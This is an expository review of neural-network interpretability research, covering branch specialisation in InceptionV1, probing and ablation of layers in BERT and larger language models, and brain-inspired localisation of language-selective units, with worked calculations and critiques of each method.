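In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect deeper inside a network. They studied InceptionV1, which has nine blocks of four branches each (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, *Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). Every branch receives the whole output of the previous block, and the block joins the four results into one list of channels. One branch applies 1×1 filters, which cover a single grid position. Two others reduce their input to fewer channels, then apply 3×3 filters in one branch and 5×5 filters in the other. The last takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood (pooling), then applies 1×1 filters. The table gives the number of units in each branch for the first two blocks.

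| Layer | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |

Voss and colleagues found 30 curve-related units in mixed3b, all in the 5×5 branch. They included detectors of single curves, double curves, circles and spirals. In mixed3a, all 9 units that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in that layer's 5×5 branch.

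If each unit falls into a branch with a probability equal to that branch's share of the layer, the chances of these arrangements are

(96/480)³⁰ = 0.2³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²¹

(32/256)⁹ = 0.125⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

which agrees with the limits that Voss and colleagues give, 1 in 10²⁰ and 1 in 10⁸. No two features can take the same unit, and allowing for that makes the figures smaller still, about 1.7 × 10⁻²³ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

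The null hypothesis in this calculation is that each feature is assigned to a random unit, independently of the others. Independence is doubtful because related shape detectors share many of their inputs, and whatever causes one to form in a branch probably causes the others to form there too. If the 30 units had formed in five groups, with each group entirely in one branch, the probability would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The calculation therefore rules out independent scattering, but it may overstate the evidence by treating 30 related units as independent.

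Voss and colleagues also chose their patterns after the fact, noticing the specialisation while browsing pictures of what the units respond to and then calculating probabilities for the clearest cases. A fair correction is to multiply each probability by the number of patterns that would have seemed equally striking. With 50 families of units, four branches and nine blocks, that number is 1,800, and the corrected probabilities are about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ for curves and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for colour. The families were defined by hand, which leaves room for bias. But even if five curve units outside the branch had been given another label, the chance of at least 30 out of 35 falling inside it would be only about 10⁻¹⁶. Selection is a bigger worry for mixed4a, whose 5×5 branch seemed to favour complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, because nobody had sorted all of that layer's units.

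### Feedback, filter width and hidden groups

Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop during training. One branch's first layer may happen to start with slightly more colour filters than the other's. The next layer in that branch can then build colour features more easily, since it receives nothing from the other branch. Once it does, training strengthens the first-layer filters that supply it with colour information, and the initial difference grows.

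Limited communication would have a similar effect. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch reduces the previous block's 256 channels to 32, and all 96 of its units take their input from those 32. Thirty units that need similar inputs can share these channels more easily than thirty unrelated units can. Both accounts are plausible, but Voss and colleagues present the loop as a hypothesis and did not track it through training.

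Voss and colleagues consider a rival explanation, that curve detectors may gather in the 5×5 branch simply because they need 5×5 filters. Szegedy and colleagues included wide filters to capture patterns spread over a larger area, and a curve is such a pattern. But Voss and colleagues note that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain similar features. If filter width alone decided the matter, there should be curve detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and colour detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, and they found neither. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) had shown that mixed3a does contain curve detectors, so these must be in its other branches.

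The reply shows that filter width alone does not determine what a branch specialises in, though width could still matter in combination with depth. AlexNet provides clearer evidence, because its two halves specialise even though every filter in the first layer covers 11×11 pixels. Training a version of InceptionV1 with equally wide filters in all four branches would test whether its branches still specialise without differences in width.

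The feedback loop explains why branches become different, but not why they differ in the same way each time. The split between colour and black-and-white reappeared when Voss and colleagues retrained AlexNet, when they divided the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes highlighted this consistency. Many in their field would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental instructions, but these branches received none.

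Voss and colleagues propose that ordinary layers already contain the same groups and that branches only make them visible. To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which come before any branching, and dropped the minus signs. They then applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. Take an invented table of connection strengths, with four first-layer units as rows and four second-layer units as columns:

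| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The decomposition gives a constant 2 everywhere plus the product of a row pattern and a column pattern, both (1, 1, −1, −1). The signs mark two groups, each connected mainly within itself.

In InceptionV1, the main pattern that Voss and colleagues plotted separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to follow frequency, or how fine the preferred stripes are. Even a table of random numbers has a strongest pattern, so the evidence lies in the match with colour. The result also led to the prediction that, with more than two branches, the units would divide by frequency as well. In a small network whose first layer had four branches, one branch specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, one in medium and mostly black-and-white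 patterns, one in medium colour patterns and one in coarse colour patterns. This supports the idea of hidden groups in early layers. Voss and colleagues offer no such analysis for curves.

### Features that cross branches

Counting units is misleading if a feature is a direction that draws on several of them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, first trained SAEs on single branches, expecting each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable filter width. A later experiment with an SAE trained on the whole of mixed3b contradicted that expectation. Many features seemed to be spread across branches, and the share of a feature's weight in the 5×5 branch ranged from almost none to about 80%.

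A share of 80% is well above an even spread, whether weight is measured by squared length or plain length. The branch has a fifth of the units, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would have 20% of its squared length there, or 45% if one compares plain lengths, since √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The features concentrated in the branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which fits the earlier count. In preliminary results for mixed5b, the network's last block, only a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

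Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined five of the six blocks in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, with SAEs that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. Features in the 5×5 branch of mixed4a tended to respond to complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had guessed. In mixed4b and mixed4c, features in the 5×5 branch tended to respond to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left, and in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species and breeds. Colour features tended to be in a 1×1 branch.

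The animal features in mixed4d had about 40 to 60% of their "total norm" in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 528 units. If a feature were spread evenly across all units, this branch would have 12% of the squared norm, or 35% if the norm is not squared, so the lower end of the range may be only slightly above chance. Bozoukov also gives examples rather than a count of all features.

He interprets the similarity between successive 5×5 branches as an extension of the feedback loop. But the branches rejoin after every block, so the 5×5 branch of mixed4c can take input from all four branches of mixed4b equally well. Filter width could equally explain why the same preference recurs in branches of the same width.

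### A family ordered by angle

The curve detectors can also be ordered by the orientation they prefer. Cammarata and colleagues studied ten units of mixed3b that detect single curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Plotted against orientation, the ten responses form a row of overlapping bumps, with one unit's response rising as another's falls. The researchers also drew artificial curves, which let them vary orientation and radius separately. The best of these raised a unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference to the responses.

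The units are not perfectly selective. For unit 379, Cammarata and colleagues sorted more than 800 images by hand and estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its average activation. They attribute much of the rest to labelling errors and to curves too faint for a person to notice.

The coverage of angles also has gaps. Units that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill them, and Gorton's SAEs found further curve features at orientations that no single unit covers. The SAEs also split one of the double-curve units into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. The curve family is therefore more complete when one looks at directions rather than only at units.

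A researcher has to sort the units by preferred angle to see this order, because the numbering within a branch is arbitrary. A unit's number identifies only its branch. If the network lists its branches in the order used in the table above, counting from zero, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b contains units 320 to 415, including unit 379. When sorted by angle, the units form a ring, because a full turn brings a curve back to where it started. Renumbering the units does not change the ring, but neighbours in it are not physically adjacent, unlike those in the orientation map in a cat's visual cortex.

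AlexNet is a partial exception, because the numbering of its channels affects what it computes. After each of its first two layers, a normalisation step reduces a channel's activation when channels with nearby numbers are active. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that the channel order is arbitrary and that they fixed it before training. The step makes neighbouring channels compete, so it does not encourage similar responses.

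Curve detectors also change in a consistent way across layers. The layer before mixed3a has detectors of small concentric curves. Curve detectors in mixed3a respond to their preferred curve and, more weakly, to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. In mixed3b, they no longer respond to the rotated curve. By mixed4a, some apparent curve detectors are better described as object detectors. Unit 406, for example, detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

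### Groups in networks without branches

If ordinary layers contain hidden groups, it should be possible to find them without knowing in advance what they do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) treated each unit as a point in a graph and linked units by the size of the weights between them or, in a separate analysis, by how closely their activations were correlated. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the graph into groups, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

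They tested each group's importance by removing it and measuring the fall in accuracy. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing a typical group caused a roughly 13 to 50% larger fall than removing a random one, depending on the clustering method. In ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier, an unusually large number of groups were highly important, but the typical group mattered slightly less than a random one.

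Hod and colleagues tested whether the units in a group detect related things by generating an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible. For VGG-16, the total activation was about 9 to 16% higher than for random groups. When units are clustered by their activations, this result is partly circular, because units that are active together on photographs will probably also respond to a single artificial image. Clustering by weights avoids this problem and gave similar gains in VGG-16.

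The groups did not specialise in classes. Removing one from VGG-16 affected the classes more evenly than removing random units did. Connectivity therefore reveals some specialised groups in ordinary networks, though their effects are modest on average. The units in a group seem to be related more by input features than by class labels. The method does not identify those features, so it cannot confirm that the groups match the colour and curve branches of InceptionV1.

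### Experts in vision models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are branches, and a small component called a router sends each input to only a few of them. Researchers usually describe an expert by the inputs it receives, for example calling it a bird expert if the router sends it images of birds.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, tested whether that description holds. They built convolutional networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts. Each image passed through three shared stages, and then a router sent it to two of the experts. The researchers trained the networks to match altered versions of the same photograph, without category labels. They then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert and measured how strongly each expert responded.

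One expert appeared to specialise in deer when tested on the ten categories of the main image collection. On THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object, it specialised in grainy, finely patterned images, whether or not they contained animals, and the deer photographs happened to have that texture.

The researchers also tried to predict routing and response strength from 66 properties that people use when judging how similar objects are, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". In the four-expert model, these properties explained 42 to 54% of the variation in the router's scores but only 13 to 20% in the experts' responses. For one expert, the best predictor of routing was "animal-related", while the best predictor of its response was "fine-grained pattern". Because the properties leave most of the variation in responses unexplained, "fine-grained pattern" is at best a partial description of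 what that expert responds to. Some of the measured responses also never occur in normal use, because the router would have sent those images to other experts.

A linear probe could also decode the ten categories, including "truck" and "bird", about equally well from any of the four experts, even though each expert had its own preferred images. The probe results therefore gave no reason to assign a category to one expert.

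One division did recur when Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained ten models of each size from different starting points and grouped all the experts by which images they treated as similar. At every model size, the experts fell into two main clusters, one for living, organic and irregularly textured things and the other mostly for artificial and geometric ones. As with AlexNet's GPUs, the split is more consistent across training runs than the position of either side. The networks were small, with about 46 million weights regardless of the number of experts, and they learned from 100,000 photographs, so large commercial models may not show the same division.

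## The order of linguistic information across the layers of language models

Layers run in a fixed order, unlike experts, which work side by side. In image classifiers, earlier layers contain colour detectors and later layers contain object detectors. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) makes the best-known claim that features are similarly ordered across the layers of a language model.

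Older programs for analysing text usually worked in stages. They labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, then identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and colleagues reported that the same order appears in the layers of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT takes in a whole sentence at once and was trained mostly to fill in hidden words, not to carry out these stages.

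### Edge probing and the average layer

In edge probing, a probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For example, given the vectors for "join" and "the board" from a sentence about somebody joining a board, it should label "the board" as the thing joined. The probe has no access to the other words, so any information about them must come from BERT's vectors. Tenney and colleagues used eight such tasks and kept BERT's weights fixed so that training the probe could not change what BERT represents.

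To find the relevant layers, they let the probe read a weighted mixture of all of them:

h = γ·(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L·h_L)

Here h_ℓ is a token's vector at layer ℓ, and layer 0 is its vector before any context has been mixed in. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and training sets them together with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ·s_ℓ

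Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on layers 1 to 3 give a score of 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.3. Weights of 0.35 on layer 1 and 0.65 on layer 3 also give 2.3, although the probe then doesn't use layer 2. In a 24-layer model, equal weights on every layer give 12, so a score near the middle may mean that the weights are spread evenly across the layers.

The second measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, then

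expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, for ℓ from 1 upwards

Suppose the score is 80 at layer 0 and rises to 88, 90 and 92 over the next three layers. The expected layer is (1·8 + 2·2 + 3·2)/12 = 1.5.

On both measures, parts of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order, at similar relative depths.

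These are differences between averages, and the stages overlap heavily. For many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixture weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a probe can predict easy cases from simple statistics in the early layers, while harder cases need later layers. For parts of speech, 89% of the labels were already correct at layer 0, so the expected layer describes only the rest.

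Some tasks fit the sequence poorly. Many entity labels, such as "person" or "organisation", were correct by layer 1, yet the mixture weights for this task were slightly higher in the high layers. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were almost equal across the layers.

Individual sentences can also depart from the order. Tenney and colleagues found that in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for the 12-layer model first labelled "toronto" as a place, then changed the label to "organisation", meaning the sports team, between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role had settled by layer 2 or 3, although it is supposed to be a later stage.

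### What the probe contributes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a conjunction. A language model has no reason to represent these invented tags. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Probe selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit, is then

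probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older language model with two main layers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise the random tags.

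The choice of measure also changed which layer seemed to represent parts of speech better, as the linear probe's results show.

| Source of the vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to decode near the input, and a probe can often use it to predict the word's part of speech. This could also make part-of-speech information appear to be in BERT's early layers.

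Control tasks have their own faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best solution to the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gives the language model the task as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

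Researchers still use such controls, designing them to rule out specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

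### Removing a property

Even a selective probe cannot show whether the model uses the information it detects. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing that property from BERT's vectors and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the part of each vector that lay along the probe's directions. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until probes did little better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w of length one, each step is

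h′ = h − (w·h)·w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading, w·h′, is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Removing hundreds of directions harms the model's predictions regardless of what those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. When no directions are removed, BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly, because this version of the test includes those words in the input.

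| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Entity labels | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
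| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing information about them did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical links is hard to interpret because the removal left so little of the vector. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

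Elazar and colleagues then removed a property at one layer and let the later layers run as usual. When the words were visible, parts of speech mattered most at layer 11, where removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 percentage points. Under the pipeline account, parts of speech would be near the bottom. Entity labels also mattered most at layer 11.

The results changed when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training. Parts of speech now mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entity labels at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. But a probe could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. So the layers where a property is easiest to decode can be far from those where removing it does the most harm.

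The method is also limited because it removes only what a linear probe can find, may remove correlated properties too, and removes a different number of directions depending on the layer and property.

In 2022 Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the probing evidence and argued that it did not establish a pipeline. In their view, the apparent order depends on how one measures it, because a probe's results also vary with the token's position, the stage of the probe's training and its random starting point. The choice of measure affected Tenney and colleagues' own results, which placed entity labels early on one measure and late on the other. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) had found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but it also found that information was more spread out across layers than the best-scoring layer suggests.

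### Skipping and swapping layers

Most current language models are generative. They predict the next token, and each position receives information only from earlier ones. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposed a coarser order for these models, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Evidence offered |
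|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join pieces of words and names | Attention goes more to nearby tokens; changing the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Build features from context | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens become more common than those that promote them |

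Neurons for particular people and places sit in early layers, which would fit the first of these stages. Syntax and meaning both fall largely within the feature engineering stage, and Lad and colleagues cite earlier work for a shift from syntax to meaning within it. They tracked progress towards a prediction with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. They stress that the stages overlap and describe averages over many kinds of token.

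They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy, except that changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of Pythia models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported similar results for deletion, where only the first layer was crucial.

The residual stream helps explain this. In an invented example, the stream is a single number, layer A adds a tenth of the current value, and layer B adds 1. If the stream starts at 10, A then B gives 12, B then A gives 12.1, and deleting either layer gives 11. The swap has little effect because both layers still add to the stream and neither's contribution depends much on the other's. In the real models, too, swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

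A strict pipeline, in which each layer needs the finished result of the one before, would fail under such changes. But a swap moves each layer by only one place, so it does not test whether an early layer could replace a late one. Average accuracy can also hide damage to particular kinds of token, as it did for single classes in image classifiers.

Stronger evidence for a division comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed mathematics problems, and measured how this changed what each later layer added to the stream. If c is a layer's usual contribution and c̄ its contribution after the skip,

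relative change = ‖c − c̄‖ / ‖c‖

A layer that usually adds (3, 4) but now adds (3, 1) has changed by 3/5 = 0.6.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers contributed much more than skipping one in the second half, though the second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current token. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The first half therefore produces information that other layers and tokens reuse, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token. The logit lens showed this refinement beginning at about the same depth. The main experiments used only ten problems and recorded the largest change across tokens and prompts, so they are better evidence that the halves differ than of how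 much they typically differ.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use later layers. Their depth score has the same form as the centre of gravity, but its weights are the measured effects of skipping layers instead of weights learned by a probe:

depth score = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

The score did not rise with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or with the number of steps in a factual question. This is evidence against the idea that a model computes the later steps of a problem in later layers. The result may reflect how large models are trained more than what transformers can do, because small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps.

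Extra layers don't seem to add new stages either. Csordás and colleagues used linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the two sizes of BERT, with the stages spread over more layers in the larger model.

### Syntax and meaning in the 2026 experiments

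In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), the last of whom is one of the pipeline's critics, returned to the question using a method that needs no probe. They compared the direction of each token's vector with the directions and lengths of the others in the same text. They call a token a repelling magnet if vectors that point its way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2 3B, repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "and". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function word or a content word reached 0.8.

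They tested the effect of these tokens only in versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. They set the vectors of strong magnets to zero and, for comparison, did the same to equal numbers of random tokens. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Layer and type of magnet | Part-of-speech tagging: random | Part-of-speech tagging: magnets | Sentiment: random | Sentiment: magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
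| 1, repelling | 74.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| 3, repelling | 85.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% |
| 10, attracting | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.7% | 85.1% |
| 12, attracting | 92.9% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 69.6% |

Early removal hurt tagging most, and late removal hurt judging whether a text was positive or negative. This causal evidence supports the view that models process syntax early and meaning late, but the tasks may also differ in how well they tolerate missing tokens, because tagging needs an answer for every token and sentiment needs only one for the whole text. Zeroing a vector also removes everything about that token, not just its grammar. The identical tagging scores at layer 10 could mean that few tokens in the tagging model were strong enough magnets to be removed, in which case that test shows little.

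Amnesic probing found that parts of speech mattered in the late layers when the words were visible, but the two results need not conflict. A tagger may depend on early function words to work out the grammar, while a model that predicts words still needs the part of speech just before its output.

Studies of newer generative models do not show a simple sequence. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) detected grammatical contrasts across many layers, but found that activation patching had its effects near particular layers. For one sentence type, two related contrasts peaked at different layers in all 13 models, so no single layer was best even for syntax.

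*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found meaning most clearly in the central layers and syntax across a wider range. Tenney and colleagues had found the reverse in BERT, with syntax concentrated in a few layers and meaning spread out. Some evidence still supports the older order, in which syntax comes before meaning. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) cites reports that grammatical errors register in earlier layers than errors of meaning, and that violations of common sense often do not register at any intermediate layer.

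Interventions support a coarse early-to-late order in which the first layer is indispensable, later layers and tokens reuse the results of the first half, and the second half refines the current prediction. In BERT, they also support a special role for early function words in tagging. The evidence for the full sequence, from parts of speech through phrases and semantic roles to coreference, still comes from decoding. When Elazar and colleagues tested parts of that sequence by intervention, the order depended on whether BERT could see the word.

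## Units that respond to language more than to non-words

Researchers can also look for single units, in any layer, that respond more to language than to other input. The idea comes from neuroscience, where the "language network" is a set of brain areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. People with damage confined to these areas have trouble with language but can often still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others are thinking.

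*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used the functional localiser for these brain areas to look for a counterpart in 18 language models.

### Choosing the units

They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer at the last token. For each unit, they then compared the size of its activations in the two conditions with Welch's t-test:

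t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/240 + v_N/240)

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and v_S and v_N are the variances. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both conditions. The denominator is about 0.073, so t is 0.2/0.073, or about 2.7.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked all of a model's units by t-value and kept the top 1%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units, of which they kept 1,310. Because the cut-off is a fixed share, the method would select that many units even if the model responded equally to both sets of stimuli. Further tests are needed to determine whether the selected units have anything in common.

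These units are coordinates of the residual stream, measured after each layer. Coordinate 412 after layer 10 and coordinate 412 after layer 11 count as two units, even though layer 11 only adds to the earlier value. Setting one to zero therefore erases what all the earlier layers have written to that coordinate.

The selected units were more concentrated in some layers than in others, and their distribution was similar before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary, so this "language network" is a list of units with no shape or borders, unlike the language areas in the brain.

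### Removing the units

AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the selected units to zero in ten of the models. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest, three times per model. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mostly test grammar, and on GLUE, which tests broader language understanding. BLiMP checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The table shows the average score over the three sets of tests.

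| Model | Intact | 0.125% removed, language | 0.125% removed, random | 1% removed, language | 1% removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Removing 0.125% of the units had a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.8) when they were language units and a small one (d = 0.1) when they were chosen at random. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

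The size of the effect varied widely between models. Removing 46 units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points, while removing 163 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than 2. With 1% of units removed, several models scored about 50% on BLiMP, the level expected from guessing, and could no longer produce sensible text. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", but with random units removed instead, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

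These results show that the selected units matter far more than random ones. Because all three sets of tests are language tests, the results don't show whether the units matter only for language.

### Comparison with the brain

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the units' activations on new stimuli of four kinds that neuroscientists use: normal sentences, scrambled real words, sentences with made-up content words, and scrambled made-up words. The human language network responds most strongly to normal sentences and least to scrambled made-up words, with the other two in between. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, but random units did not. The language units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to sentences.

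The top and bottom of this profile follow largely from how the units were chosen. The two middle conditions and the non-linguistic stimuli are better evidence because they were not used to choose the units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the units to predict brain scans of people reading. Small sets of language units did better than equally small random sets, but the advantage disappeared as the sets grew. In a permutation test, the advantage was significant for sets of up to 0.0625% of a model's units (81 units in the 8-billion-parameter Llama) on one collection of scans, and up to 0.25% on the other. At 1%, the size used to define the language network, neither difference was significant (p = 0.084 and p = 0.458). A large random sample apparently carries about as much information about these brain responses as the selected units.

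### Reasoning and theory of mind

The method worked less well for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network is more active during difficult tasks, so its localiser compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe, so its localiser compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps.

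AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of units for each network and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems or questions about characters' beliefs. They found signs of specialised units for mathematics in three of the ten models and for theory of mind in four. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the mathematics units lowered the score from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing either the mathematics units or random units lowered the score from 48.8% to between 39% and 40%. The same model's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 81.8% to 77.1% without its theory of mind units, but to 46.9% without random units.

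Some of these tests could not have detected specialisation. The mathematics problems had four options, and two of the models scored 28% or less before any units were removed, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Two of the original authors joined a follow-up with larger models and more tests. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, studied 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effects of removing the 1% of units with the highest t, the 1% with the lowest, and a random 1%, drawn 15 times.

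Removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than the control removals did on any of the six tests. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than either of the other removals. Removing units chosen with the arithmetic localiser also harmed performance on all three theory of mind tests more than removing units chosen with the theory of mind localiser did.

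The units with the lowest t values are an odd control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, but their t values are strongly negative, so they distinguish the two conditions too, in the opposite direction. The formula Jamaa and colleagues give also uses signed activations, so a unit that changes from −1 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones would rank at the bottom, although its response has grown in size. This makes it less surprising that removing these units causes damage.

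This does not validate the theory of mind localiser, because the comparison with the arithmetic units doesn't depend on the bottom units. Ten stories of each kind may be too few to rank more than 100,000 units reliably. Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localiser, which uses 24 times as many stimuli and had given consistent results.

### Outliers and general damage

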